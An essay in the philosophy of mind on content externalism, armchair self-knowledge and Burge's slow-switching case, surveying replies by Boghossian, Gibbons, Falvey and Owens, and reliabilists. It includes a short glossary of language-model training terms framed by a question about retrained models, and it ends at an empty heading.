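# Slow switching, memory and self-knowledge: can a retrained model know what its own concepts mean?

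## Externalism about meaning and what people know of their own thoughts

Content externalism is the view that what a thought or a word is about depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. Externalists hold that two people could match in every internal respect and still think different thoughts, because they live among different things or different speakers. This is a stronger claim than the one everyone accepts, that surroundings cause people to think what they think. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the best-known arguments for externalism in the 1970s and early 1980s, and it is now more popular than its rival, internalism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*.

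Externalism seems to conflict with the old idea that people can know their own thoughts without investigation. A woman who wonders what she is thinking does not ordinarily run a chemical test or consult a dictionary. But if her surroundings help determine what her thoughts are about, it is not obvious how she can know her thoughts without examining those surroundings.

The content of a thought is how the thought represents the world. A belief is true if the world is that way. Concepts are the components of contents. Someone who believes that water is wet and someone who hopes that water is cheap have different thoughts, but both use the concept of water. A thought is occurrent if it passes through the mind at a particular time, like a sudden worry about the stove. A standing thought is a lasting state, such as the belief that Paris is in France, which a person keeps while asleep.

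### Putnam's Twin Earth

Putnam began with the meaning of words, where philosophers of language distinguish extension from intension. A term's extension is the set of things it is true of, and its intension is roughly the concept that goes with it. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different intensions. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) identified two assumptions behind the traditional theory of meaning. The first was that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the second was that intension determines extension, so that terms with the same intension must be true of the same things.

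In a later, longer paper, *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), Putnam added that philosophers had usually understood psychological states narrowly. A state is narrow if a person can be in it without anyone or anything else existing. Jealousy, as people ordinarily understand it, is not narrow, because nobody can be jealous of Maria unless Maria exists. If states are understood narrowly, the two assumptions together imply that a speaker's state fixes a word's intension, which in turn fixes its extension, so two speakers in the same narrow state must use the word for the same things. Putnam set out to describe two speakers who are in the same narrow state but use a word for different things.

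Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a long chemical formula, rather than H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. The inhabitants call it "water", though philosophers now call it twater. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

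In 1750, scientists on both planets were still about fifty years from discovering the difference between the liquids. Oscar, an ordinary English speaker on Earth, and his counterpart, Twin Oscar, may be exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Even so, Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and Twin Oscar's is true of XYZ. The two men are in the same narrow state but their words have different extensions, so the two traditional assumptions cannot both be right.

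Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" already picked out H2O in 1750, rather than covering any clear, drinkable liquid until chemists narrowed it. He based this on an account of how people introduce such words. Someone who points to a glass and calls the liquid "water" means the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. (She also presupposes that the glass holds what her community normally calls "water"; if it turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the definition.) Which samples count as the same liquid is a scientific question, and speakers can intend their word to apply according to the answer long before anyone knows it. So an Englishman of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, and later chemists would have exposed the mistake without changing the word's meaning. Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that pointing at samples could not have isolated the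 right liquid before modern chemistry, and that Putnam had merely stipulated the result.

A smaller difficulty is that human bodies consist mostly of water, so the two Oscars could not strictly be duplicates. Putnam's other examples avoid it. In one, people on Twin Earth make their pots out of molybdenum and call the metal "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell the difference. Putnam also said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was the same, a common deciduous tree, but his word "elm" was true of elms and his word "beech" of beeches. He concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", and he explained the elm case by a division of linguistic labor. Most people who use the word "gold" cannot test for gold, and they rely on others in the community who can.

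### Burge's arthritis case

Putnam argued that the twins' words differ in meaning but allowed that their psychological states were the same. Colin McGinn and Burge soon pointed out that the same reasoning applies to thought. When Oscar sincerely says "water is wet", he believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar believes that twater is wet. He has never seen water or talked with anyone who has, so it is hard to see how he could have a belief about it.

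Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, gave a separate argument that does not involve a second planet or an exotic liquid. He describes a competent, intelligent English speaker who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. The man also comes to believe that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He tells his doctor, who replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

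Burge then asks the reader to imagine the same man with the same history up to that visit, including his diseases, sensations, bodily motions and the words he has heard and spoken, but in a different community. Doctors and dictionaries there apply "arthritis" to a wider group of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, so his remark to his doctor could be correct.

Burge concludes that in the imagined situation the man has no beliefs about arthritis. Nobody around him uses a word for that disease in a way that could have given him the concept, and his own word "arthritis" applies to different things. His thoughts therefore have different contents from the ones he actually has, although he is the same in every respect that doesn't involve other people. Burge remarked that the man could have dropped dead at the moment he first voiced his fear, so the argument does not depend on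 how he would later respond to correction.

Burge's case greatly widens externalism. Putnam's main example works for natural kinds, whose hidden structure may be unknown to everyone, while Burge's works for any word that a person can use competently without fully understanding it. He thought that this included words for artifacts, colors and social roles. In both examples, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, people can think about things without knowing everything about them, and their surroundings fill in what they do not know.

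Burge's argument depends on its first step, in which a man who misunderstands arthritis nevertheless has the concept. Donald Davidson, also an externalist, doubted this step. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he recalled having thought that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. Suppose that he and a better-informed friend had both said "Carl has arthritis". Anyone passing Davidson's remark on to a distant doctor would have had to add that he had an odd idea of the disease. Davidson concluded that the two men had not expressed quite the same thought. He based externalism on a simpler idea, that words and thoughts get their subject matter from the causal history in which people learn and use them. For example, a sentence that someone holds true when, and only when, the moon is in sight probably means something like "there's the moon".

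### The conflict with armchair self-knowledge

Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, gives an everyday example of the self-knowledge that externalism seems to threaten. Someone thinks that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, and knows at once that this is what she thought. She cannot have worked it out from her behavior, because the thought has not yet had time to affect it. Philosophers call this armchair self-knowledge, meaning knowledge of one's own thoughts gained without investigating one's surroundings. It need not be infallible, and its defenders admit that people deceive themselves about what they want and believe.

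The two theses in tension, close to the form they take in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), are these:

- Externalism: the thinker's surroundings partly determine the content of her thoughts.
- Armchair self-knowledge: a thinker can know from the armchair what content her thoughts have.

Writers on the subject often say that a person knows her thoughts "a priori". Strictly, the term covers knowledge whose justification does not depend on experience, as in arithmetic, but writers in this debate use it more loosely. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, applies it to any knowledge obtained without empirical investigation, including what a person learns by introspection.

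Externalism and self-knowledge seem incompatible even if nobody travels between Earth and Twin Earth. Oscar, on Earth, looks at a glass of water and thinks that it is a glass of water. Twin Oscar looks at a glass of twater and says the same words to himself. Each is right about his glass. But what they find when they introspect matches exactly, so nothing Oscar can find by reflection shows that his thought is about water. It seems to follow that neither man knows what he thinks. Davidson called this result a transposed image of Cartesian skepticism. Descartes worried that he could be wrong about the world even though he knew his own mind. Here, people's beliefs about the world are mostly true, but they don't know what they believe.

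Several philosophers had accepted the inference by then. Andrew Woodfield wrote in 1982 that another person might be better placed than the thinker to know which thought the thinker was having. Jerry Fodor and John Searle agreed that people would lose their special authority over their thoughts if outside factors helped to determine them, and both held that thoughts are in the head, or very nearly so. Davidson wanted to keep both externalism and this authority. Oscar and Twin Oscar each answer correctly when asked what they believe, using the same words with different meanings. Davidson asked what either man failed to know. He also argued that a thought can be an inner state, identical with a state of the body, even though people identify it by its outside causes.

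McKinsey thought this defense too weak. He argued that access to an inner episode matters little unless the person also knows the episode as a thought that water is wet; otherwise, for all she knows, it might be indigestion. This objection is fair against a defense that rests only on thoughts being inner. It is less effective against Davidson's observation that both men report their beliefs correctly, though a correct report does not by itself amount to knowledge.

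Boghossian set out a short argument that Oscar cannot know by introspection that he is thinking about water. To know this, Oscar must know that his concept is of water and not twater. That requires knowing which liquid he has been dealing with, and he cannot learn that by introspection. Boghossian himself judged the argument too quick, since a person can know by looking that she holds a dime without being able to tell it from every imaginable counterfeit. He also agreed that a person can know a property without knowing the facts that underlie it. For example, she can see that a coin is round while knowing nothing about the molecules at its edge.

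He did insist that nobody can tell by mere inspection that a thing has a relational property, meaning one it has through its relations to other things. Suppose that all coins looked alike and that each coin's value depended on the mint that struck it. Nobody could then learn a coin's value just by looking at it. If the content of a thought is relational in this way, people cannot learn it just by looking inward either. This is a strong argument against the idea that people know their thoughts by a kind of inner observation. Davidson and Burge reject that idea, so the dispute is about whether they can explain self-knowledge without it.

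McKinsey argued for the same conflict by asking what Oscar could deduce if both theses were true. Oscar knows a priori that he is thinking that water is wet. If externalism is a conceptual truth, he also knows a priori that nobody can think this unless some condition on the outside world holds, for instance that water exists. He could then conclude that water exists without investigating the world, which is absurd. The usual reply is that the second premise is not a priori. Twin Earth supports the claim that dealings with water are enough to give Oscar the concept, but it does not show that they are necessary. Burge had suggested that someone on a waterless planet might arrive at the concept by theorizing about H2O.

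### Internalism and narrow content

The puzzle does not arise in this form for philosophers who reject externalism. Searle, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, among others, deny that the thought experiments show what Putnam and Burge claimed. Segal points out that people reason with concepts of ghosts and phlogiston, which pick out nothing in the environment, and suggests that Burge's patient has a private concept that he mistakenly attaches to the word "arthritis". Other philosophers accept externalism about ordinary content but add a second kind, called narrow content. *Narrow Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this kind depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties, so exact duplicates must share it. On David Chalmers's version, a narrow content is a function from environments to ordinary contents, which yields water for Oscar's environment and twater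 for his twin's. Since the twins have the same narrow content, neither has to tell his own from the other's. But Boghossian argued that if a thought's causal role in reasoning and behavior fixes its narrow content, introspection is no better at revealing narrow content than ordinary content, because discovering what a thing causes takes observation over time.

### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. In pre-training, developers run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, more selective set of examples or feedback, usually to make the model follow instructions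 or perform a particular task. Continued pre-training resumes the original kind of training on new text, such as medical papers or recent news. "Further training" covers both fine-tuning and continued pre-training. A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at one point in its training. The context window is the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. Text in it affects the output but normally doesn't change the weights. An internal activation is a number that the model computes while turning a particular input into output, and it varies with the input even when the weights stay the same.

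## Burge's slow-switching case of 1988 and his reply to it

In *Individualism and Self-Knowledge*, Burge (1988) considered a person who moves back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth without knowing it, whereas Putnam's Oscar and Twin Oscar each spend their whole lives on one planet. Each time, she stays long enough to acquire the local concepts. Burge stipulated that she is definitely thinking one thought on some occasions and definitely thinking its twin on others. After decades of this, someone tells her about the moves and asks when they took place. In his description of the case, which Kraay (2002) quotes in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, Burge suggests that she could not pick out the Twin Earth periods by comparing them with her periods on Earth.

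Philosophers call this slow switching and have retold the case many times. The thesis *Content Externalism and the Problem of Self-Knowledge* describes Slow-Switching Sally, who comes from Earth but has unknowingly spent about half her life on Twin Earth. She might spend seven months on one planet, then thirteen on the other, and so on.

### Why the switch has to be slow

Suppose that Sally has just arrived on Twin Earth for the first time. She looks at a lake and says "That's water." Externalists generally hold that her word still refers to H2O, so what she says is false. She learned the word on Earth from people who used it for H2O, and until now she had used it only for H2O herself. Putnam's visitors from Earth also assume at first that they have found water, but Sally, unlike them, does not know she has travelled. A quick switch does not change the content of her thoughts, because content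 depends on a history of dealings with things and people, and one glance at a lake adds very little to it.

During a long stay on Twin Earth, Sally drinks XYZ, washes in it, gets used to calling it "water" and talks about it with Twin Earthians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites these habits to explain why her word eventually comes to refer to XYZ. Externalists conclude that if her word now refers to something else, the concept it expresses has changed too.

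Externalists differ over which of these dealings matters most. Followers of Burge hold that Sally's thoughts change because she has left one linguistic community and joined another, while followers of Saul Kripke hold that they change because her word now names a different natural kind. But Kripke also held that a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that goes back to an original naming. If Sally's chain still ends with the people who first named water on Earth, her word should refer to H2O however long she stays away. *Content Externalism and the Problem of Self-Knowledge* treats this result as implausible and concludes that a follower of Kripke needs a different account of "water".

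Jane Heal, building on Putnam, proposed in 1998 that people apply a word like "water" by comparing new samples with ones they remember and can recognize again. After Sally has been on Twin Earth for a while, the samples she remembers come from there, and they set the standard for what counts as water. Heal also pointed out that it is hard to say when such a change is complete.

Sally notices none of this, because the two liquids seem the same to her. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian added that the twin thoughts play the same part in her reasoning and come with the same experiences, if they come with any. She may never have heard of Twin Earth, or of the idea that content depends on surroundings. If someone asked her just after a change whether she had recently been using a similar but different concept, she would presumably say no.

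### What becomes of the old concept

When Burge describes the case, he mentions the concepts that the traveller acquires but does not mention her losing any. Philosophers have understood the outcome in several ways.

On one reading, the concept of twater replaces the concept of water, and the reverse happens if Sally goes back to Earth for long enough, so she never has both at once. Boghossian thought that people usually told the story this way, and he followed them to keep things simple. Peter Ludlow and Anthony Brueckner also assume replacement, and Kraay groups Sven Bernecker with them. Ludlow argued that a person's current surroundings determine the contents of her current thoughts, so Sally's earlier contents must fade once she lives among new things and new speakers.

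The other main reading is addition, on which Sally ends up with both concepts and does not realize that she has two. Her word "water" becomes ambiguous, expressing the concept of water when she describes her childhood and the concept of twater when she asks a waiter on Twin Earth for a glass of "water". John Gibbons, who defended this reading in 1996, said that it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a concept, but not how it could take one away. Burge agreed in 1998, writing that "cohabitation was always the assumed case". He explained that he had thought replacement clearly implausible, so he had not argued against it in 1988.

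The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* lists Boghossian among those who favor addition. This is a little misleading, because although he called addition coherent and "a lot more interesting", he set it aside and built his argument on replacement.

Whether people in Sally's position would keep their old concepts is partly an empirical question, and Kraay observes that neither Burge nor Ludlow offers scientific evidence. He prefers addition because replacement would leave Sally unable to remember her earlier thoughts. That does not show that addition would happen, but it may be enough for a defender of externalism, who only has to show that her view does not commit her to replacement.

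On one less popular reading, Sally acquires a disjunctive concept, true of anything that is either water or twater, so she is right to call the liquid "water" on both planets. Bernecker briefly considered whether she has a concept covering both liquids for some time just after a switch. On another reading, her word is indeterminate, and there is no fact about which concept it expresses. An externalist might also say that it expresses more than one concept at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these last two as options for externalists, without attributing either to anyone.

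Indeterminacy looks more attractive given a question that Boghossian raised about addition, using Burge's example of arthritis. Suppose that someone has both the ordinary concept of arthritis and tharthritis, the broader concept of Burge's imagined community. He thinks "I have arthritis." What makes this particular thought involve one concept and not the other? Boghossian was asking what the answer depends on, not how the thinker could find it out. It cannot depend simply on which planet the thinker is on, because then a quick switch would change his thoughts. The words, the feelings and the role in reasoning are the same for both thoughts, so they cannot settle it either.

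Heal illustrated the difficulty with a sentence Oscar might say after a switch: water is the only thing he drinks now, but years ago he drank water with gin. The first "water" seems to be about the liquid in front of him, which is twater. If he uses the word in the same sense throughout, the second "water" is about twater too. But we could equally well start from the second "water", which seems to be about what he drank on Earth, and conclude that the first is about water. Heal did not think either line of reasoning automatically takes priority.

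Sanford Goldberg tentatively proposed in 2005 that one should normally interpret a person by her present surroundings. He thought there may be reason to do otherwise if she has only just arrived, if her grounds for a belief make sense only in relation to the earlier place, or if she means to report a particular event that happened there. He was less sure about the last two conditions, but thought either was enough if she would also reject the Twin Earth interpretation on learning about the switch. These guidelines help more with a memory of a particular glass of gin than with a passing thought that water is wet, which need not be about any particular occasion. Burge avoids the problem in his 1988 case by stipulating that the traveller is definitely thinking one thought or the other at the moments he considers.

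### A judgment that contains its own subject

If Sally cannot tell a water thought from a twater thought, she seems not to know which one she is having. Burge denied that this follows. He began with Descartes's "I think", which nobody can think falsely, and argued that some judgments with more content are like it. One of his examples was "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Making such a judgment is enough to make it true. Burge called these judgments basic self-knowledge, and philosophers also call them self-verifying.

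On Earth, before any switch, Sally uses the sentence "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" to judge that she is thinking that water is wet. She has to think that water is wet to make this judgment, so the judgment is true. Years later, on Twin Earth, she says the same words to herself. If "water" now expresses her concept of twater, she judges that she is thinking that twater is wet. This judgment is also true, because she has to think that twater is wet to make it. She was also right on her first day there, when the word still expressed the concept of water.

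To be wrong, Sally would have to judge that she was thinking about water when the thought inside the judgment was about twater. This cannot happen, because the judgment and the thought inside it involve the same use of the same concept, so whatever gives the thought its content also gives the judgment its content. This holds however the switch is interpreted. If Sally has two concepts, the judgment uses whichever one the thought uses. If it is indeterminate which concept she is using, what she judges is indeterminate in the same way.

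A friend on Earth who said that Sally was thinking about water could easily be wrong, because the friend's judgment does not contain Sally's thought. Perceptual judgments can be wrong for a similar reason, since judging that there is a barn ahead does not put one there. Burge pointed out that people can still know things by perception without first knowing all the conditions that make such knowledge possible, and he saw no reason to demand more of self-knowledge. Sally's surroundings have to be right for her to think about twater, but she does not have to check them. As Bernecker (2025) puts it in *Remembering Memory*, her ability to think the thought shows that the conditions for thinking it are met.

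Burge traced this guarantee to the judgment's reference to itself. T. Parent objected that self-reference would tie the judgment only to itself, and not to the simpler thought that water is wet. Parent attributed the guarantee to the judgment's structure instead. Making the judgment includes having the thought, just as writing "I am thinking that water is wet" includes writing "water is wet". On this account, the words "with this very thought" are unnecessary. The correction seems right, and it does not change Burge's conclusion.

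It is less clear that such a judgment amounts to knowledge. The handout *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) compares it with "I am here now", which is also true whenever someone thinks it, even if that person is lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, some critics also doubt that the victim of a slow switch understands her own thought well enough to know it.

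In a 1996 paper, Burge tried to supply what was missing. People sometimes reason critically, meaning they treat their reasons as reasons and ask whether they are good. They could not do this without knowing what they think, so Burge concluded that they are entitled to their judgments about their own thoughts, even after a slow switch. Christopher Peacocke suspected that such judgments can play a part in critical reasoning only because people are already entitled to them. If so, the entitlement still needs an explanation.

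### How much the reply covers

Boghossian argued that even if self-verifying judgments are knowledge, they are only a small part of what people know about their own minds. They do not include knowledge of standing beliefs. A man can judge that he believes his brother is honest when he does not believe it, and the judgment does not give him the belief. The same is true of desires and fears, including sudden ones. A woman can judge that she is afraid of flying without being afraid, because the judgment does not produce fear.

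The last limit Boghossian identifies is that judgments about past thoughts are not self-verifying, however recent the thought. A person can judge "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" without having had the earlier thought. He considered this the most damaging gap, because people typically have a thought first and then know, immediately and without inference, what it was. A judgment that contained the thought would have been self-verifying, but that does not explain how people know the thought through a later judgment that does not contain it.

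Philosophers disagree about how to respond to the limits of Burge's account on beliefs, desires and fears. Peacocke, Crispin Wright and others have tried to extend the account to standing states. Bernecker accepts the limit and thinks other externalists should too. In his view, a person has special authority about the content of her thought, but not about whether she believes it, hopes it or is merely considering it. Kraay replies that people obviously have a good deal of authority about such things, so an account that leaves it out explains very little. In 1996 Burge described self-verifying judgments as a significant part of everyday mental life, but two years later he called them a small subclass of the self-knowledge for which people have special authority.

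Some of these gaps matter more than others for Sally. If she judges that she is afraid that the water is poisoned, she may be wrong about being afraid, but that error has nothing to do with switching. A standing belief is more troublesome if she has both concepts, because she may have formed a belief about water on Earth and kept it, but now report it using the concept of twater. Her earlier thoughts raise the same problem on either of the main readings, because she may have had a thought using one concept and now report it using the other.

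Burge noticed in 1988 that Sally might find out about the switches and ask herself, "Was I thinking yesterday about water or twater?" He accepted that she might not know the answer, and that finding out might require information about her surroundings. He said that questions about memory needed a more complicated account, which he did not give there. Boghossian found the concession puzzling, because it implied that she could know today what she was thinking and no longer know it tomorrow, even if she forgot nothing.

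## The discrimination argument, relevant alternatives and reliabilism

Boghossian also argued, in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, that someone in Sally's position does not know what she is thinking even while she is thinking it. This argument does not depend on memory. As his example of the dime showed, a person can know something without ruling out every conceivable possibility, but she does have to rule out some, which philosophers call relevant alternatives. If many counterfeit dimes are nearby and she cannot tell them from real ones, she does not know that she is holding a dime, even if the one in her hand is real. Boghossian thought that slow switches put people in a similar position with respect to their own thoughts.

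### Boghossian's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A person knows something only if she can rule out every relevant alternative to it.
2. For someone who has undergone slow switches, having the twin thought is a relevant alternative to having the thought she actually has.
3. She cannot rule out the twin thought by reflection.

It follows that she does not know by reflection what she is thinking.

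The best-known example in support of the first premise comes from Alvin Goldman (1976), and Mulnix applies it to self-knowledge in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn from a short distance in good light. Ordinarily he would know that it is a barn. But suppose the area is full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and Henry is looking at a real one. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but he doesn't seem to know that he is seeing a barn. Goldman's explanation was that Henry would have believed the same thing if he had been looking at a façade. It is not clear how close the façades have to be to matter, and Mulnix asks whether they would if they were all two miles away. It is easier to say that the alternative is relevant in Sally's case, since she has spent years on both planets.

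Boghossian argued that the twin thought is relevant even if Sally has never heard of Twin Earth. Similarly, a person surrounded by counterfeit dimes does not know that his own is real, even if he is unaware of the counterfeits. On the replacement reading, Sally has only one of the two concepts at a time, so she cannot even consider the possibility she needs to rule out. Boghossian did not think this helped her, because someone without the concept of counterfeit money would still not know that he had a dime in a place full of counterfeits. He added that readers who doubt this can suppose that Sally has both concepts.

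He held the third premise because the two thoughts seem the same to her. To find out which one she was having, she would have to reason from evidence about her surroundings, and she lacks that evidence. He therefore doubted that she could know her thought at all, let alone directly.

Burge had argued that Sally's judgment about her present thought is bound to be true. This does not immediately answer Boghossian, because Henry's belief is true as well. The dispute is largely about whether it matters that Henry could easily have been wrong and Sally could not.

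### Who has to rule out the twin thought?

Ted Warfield replied in 1992 that the argument establishes only that if a person undergoes slow switches, she does not know her thoughts by introspection. Externalism does not imply that anybody undergoes them, so the argument shows at most that externalism is consistent with a lack of self-knowledge. Someone who has always lived on Earth may still know her thoughts by introspection.

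Peter Ludlow objected in 1995 that slow switches may be common in ordinary life, for instance when people move between groups that use a word differently. Warfield answered that even if this were true, it would show only that people in the actual world lack self-knowledge. It would not show that externalism and self-knowledge are incompatible, because incompatible theses cannot both be true in any possible world. He is right about what "incompatible" means, but this doesn't help much if someone wants to know whether she knows her own thoughts. Ludlow thought that losing self-knowledge in the actual world would be bad enough for externalists, and Mulnix agrees with him. She also describes Warfield as holding that twin thoughts are never relevant, even if switches happen, but the argument she quotes from him grants that they are relevant for people who undergo switches.

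Contextualists say that whether an alternative is relevant depends on the standards for knowledge in a particular conversation. Someone who looks out of the window normally counts as knowing that it is raining, but looking is no longer enough if she is talking to a skeptic who asks how she knows that she isn't dreaming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of externalism, including Jakob Hohwy, treat slow switching as a skeptical possibility of this sort. This would explain why people seem to lose their self-knowledge when they discuss Twin Earth and regain it afterwards. It is a good defense of Oscar's self-knowledge, since he has never left Earth, but a weaker defense of Sally's, because where she has lived makes the twin thought relevant to her whether or not anyone mentions it.

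Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, argues that philosophers should not rely on switches being imaginary, because if they did, they would have to find out whether people undergo switches before taking a view on self-knowledge. A better reply would show that Sally herself knows what she is thinking.

### Knowing a thought and comparing it with another

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens proposed a reply of this kind in 1994. They distinguished knowing the content of a thought from comparative knowledge of content, which is knowing whether two of one's thoughts, or a thought and its Twin Earth counterpart, have the same content. Sally might know that she is thinking that twater is wet without knowing whether she was thinking the same thing when she used those words as a child.

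Externalists generally concede that Sally lacks comparative knowledge, and there may be reasons to concede this anyway. Owens (1992), in *Psychophysical supervenience*, had already denied that a rational person can always tell whether her attitudes are the same or different without knowing anything about the outside world. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, gives a parallel from ordinary knowledge, where a person can know that one sample is water and that another is H2O without knowing that water is H2O.

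Anthony Brueckner argued in 1990 that knowledge of content requires some comparative knowledge. If I know that I am thinking that water is dripping, then I also know that I am not thinking that twater is dripping. But if I were on Twin Earth thinking about twater, everything would seem the same to me, so I do not know that I am not thinking about twater. Therefore I do not know that I am thinking about water. Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, replies that people know their parents when they see them, even though they could not tell their parents from doubles on Twin Earth. This answers Brueckner for people who stay on one planet. But if doubles often took my parents' place, I would not know my parents by sight, and Sally's situation is more like that.

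Jackman also argues that internalism implies a lack of comparative knowledge, and in more ordinary cases. When Burge's patient accepts that arthritis cannot spread to his thigh, he says that he used to have a false belief about arthritis. Internalists typically say that he had a true belief about tharthritis, and that his concept changed when he accepted the correction. If asked whether he had recently been using a different concept, he would say no. On the internalist's account he would be wrong, although he has forgotten nothing. Such corrections are much more common than switches between planets like Sally's. An externalist can at least trace Sally's mistake to her ignorance of where she has been, whereas the patient need not be ignorant of anything outside him.

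Some internalists say the patient concedes only that his way of talking hindered communication, not that his belief was false. Jackman finds this implausible as a claim about what people have in mind when they accept a correction, and the patient does seem to think he was wrong about his leg. If so, a lack of comparative knowledge is not a good reason to prefer internalism. But it could still be a reason to doubt that people know their thoughts, whether or not internalism is right.

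### Tracking the truth

Falvey and Owens defended Sally by asking what it takes to rule out an alternative. One answer comes from Robert Nozick, who proposed in 1981 that people know things by tracking the truth. If the belief had been false, the person would not have held it. Applied to relevant alternatives, the idea gives the following test:

*A person does not know that p if, were some relevant alternative to p true instead, her grounds would still lead her to believe that p.*

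Henry fails the test, because he would still have believed that he was seeing a barn if he had been looking at a façade.

Now suppose that Sally is on Earth, thinking that water is wet, and judges that this is what she is thinking. The relevant alternative is that she is thinking that twater is wet. She passes the test because, if she were thinking that, her judgment would use the same concept as her thought, and she would believe that she was thinking about twater rather than water.

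She also passes on Twin Earth, where she is thinking about twater and the relevant alternative is thinking about water. She would express her judgment in the same words on both planets, but what she believes about her thought changes whenever the thought does.

Her beliefs about the liquid itself are less reliable. If someone on Earth secretly filled her glass with XYZ, she would still believe that it held water. If this is a relevant alternative, she does not know what is in the glass, but she still knows what she is thinking about it.

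Passing the test cannot be enough for knowledge. Someone who guesses that 1,009 is prime passes the test, because 1,009 could not have failed to be prime, but he doesn't know that it is prime. Sally's judgment could not have been false either, so Falvey and Owens need some reason to think she is not in the same position as the guesser.

### Gibbons on decoy ducks

Gibbons offers a reason, based on how people form beliefs about their thoughts. He holds that a conscious thought causes a belief, usually an unconscious one, that the person is having that thought, and gives this belief part of its content. If Sally thinks that twater is boiling, the thought causes her to believe that she thinks twater is boiling, and the concept of twater in that belief comes from the thought. Her concept of belief does not come from the thought, which is not about belief. Gibbons therefore claims to explain how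 people know the contents of their thoughts, but not how they know whether they are believing or hoping.

He compares this with looking for water. A person walking around her kitchen counts as looking for water because of the desires and intentions that cause her to walk around. She does not have to examine them to make sure she is looking for water and not something else. In the same way, Sally does not have to examine her thought, or her surroundings, to make sure her belief about the thought is a belief about twater.

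This account has an advantage over Burge's, because it also covers thoughts that a person has first and judges afterwards. For Gibbons the thought and the belief about it are separate, and the thought causes the belief. He admits that he cannot say exactly what kind of causation is needed.

Gibbons thinks that Boghossian wrongly assumed that ruling out an alternative takes reasoning. Suppose that you see a duck on a pond with some decoys. If the decoys are so lifelike that you would have taken one for a duck, you do not know that you are seeing a duck. But if they are crude enough that you would have recognized one as a decoy, you do know, even if you never thought about decoys. Whether you know depends on what you would have believed if you had been looking at a decoy.

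Gibbons argues that Sally's case is like the pond with crude decoys. If she had been thinking about twater, she would have correctly believed that she was. She is not right by accident, because her thought produces her belief about it. This also distinguishes her from someone who guesses that a number is prime, because his guess has nothing to do with what makes the number prime.

The comparison is imperfect, because a person who can recognize decoys would notice the difference between a decoy and a duck, while Sally would notice nothing and would say the same words in either case. Gibbons has shown that Sally's beliefs about her thoughts vary with those thoughts. Anyone who thinks that discrimination requires noticing a difference can still deny that she discriminates between them. But then it is less obvious that knowledge always requires discrimination, since the reason for requiring it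 in Henry's case was that he could so easily have been wrong.

### What reliabilists can say

Reliabilists hold that knowledge or justification depends on how reliably people form their beliefs, whether or not they can show that they are reliable. Michaelian distinguishes two versions. Counterfactual reliabilists use the tracking idea and ask whether a person would have been right about this particular matter if things had been different. Process reliabilists ask whether the process that produced the belief generally produces more true beliefs than false ones.

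Michaelian's defense of Sally depends on the assumption that when a person has a thought and introspects, the thought reliably causes her to believe that she has a thought with that content. If so, then if Sally had been thinking about twater, she would probably have believed that she was. Her actual belief therefore counts as knowledge on either version of reliabilism, and Boghossian's third premise is false.

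On the same assumption, Michaelian argues that reliabilism supports a modest kind of privileged access, in which introspection that is working properly gives people justified beliefs about the contents of their present thoughts. He does not claim that introspection is infallible or would work in every possible world, and he does not extend the claim to past thoughts. Larkin (2002), in *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, had also recommended a reliabilism on which introspection merely happens to be reliable. He doubted that introspection could be immune to brute error, meaning error not due to any fault in the thinker.

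Michaelian's assumption is open to question because psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes when they introspect. He concedes that these findings could make introspection look unreliable, but argues that current theories of how people attribute mental states give reason to define the process so that it counts as reliable. His claim is empirical, so reliabilists cannot settle it by reflecting on Twin Earth.

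Treating self-knowledge as just one more reliable process also has an odd consequence. Brie Gertler imagined a neuroscientist, Nora, who connects herself and her friend Nick to a monitoring device. The device causes Nora to believe that Nick is thinking about gin whenever he is, and prevents her from believing it at any other time. A reliabilist seems forced to say that Nora knows about Nick's gin thoughts as well as he does. Gertler took this as a reason to reject the purely causal account. Michaelian accepts the result because he does not think introspection has to be better than every other possible method. This seems reasonable if the question is only whether Nick knows what he is thinking, but reliabilism then does not explain why his knowledge should be special.

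### Objections to the reliabilist reply

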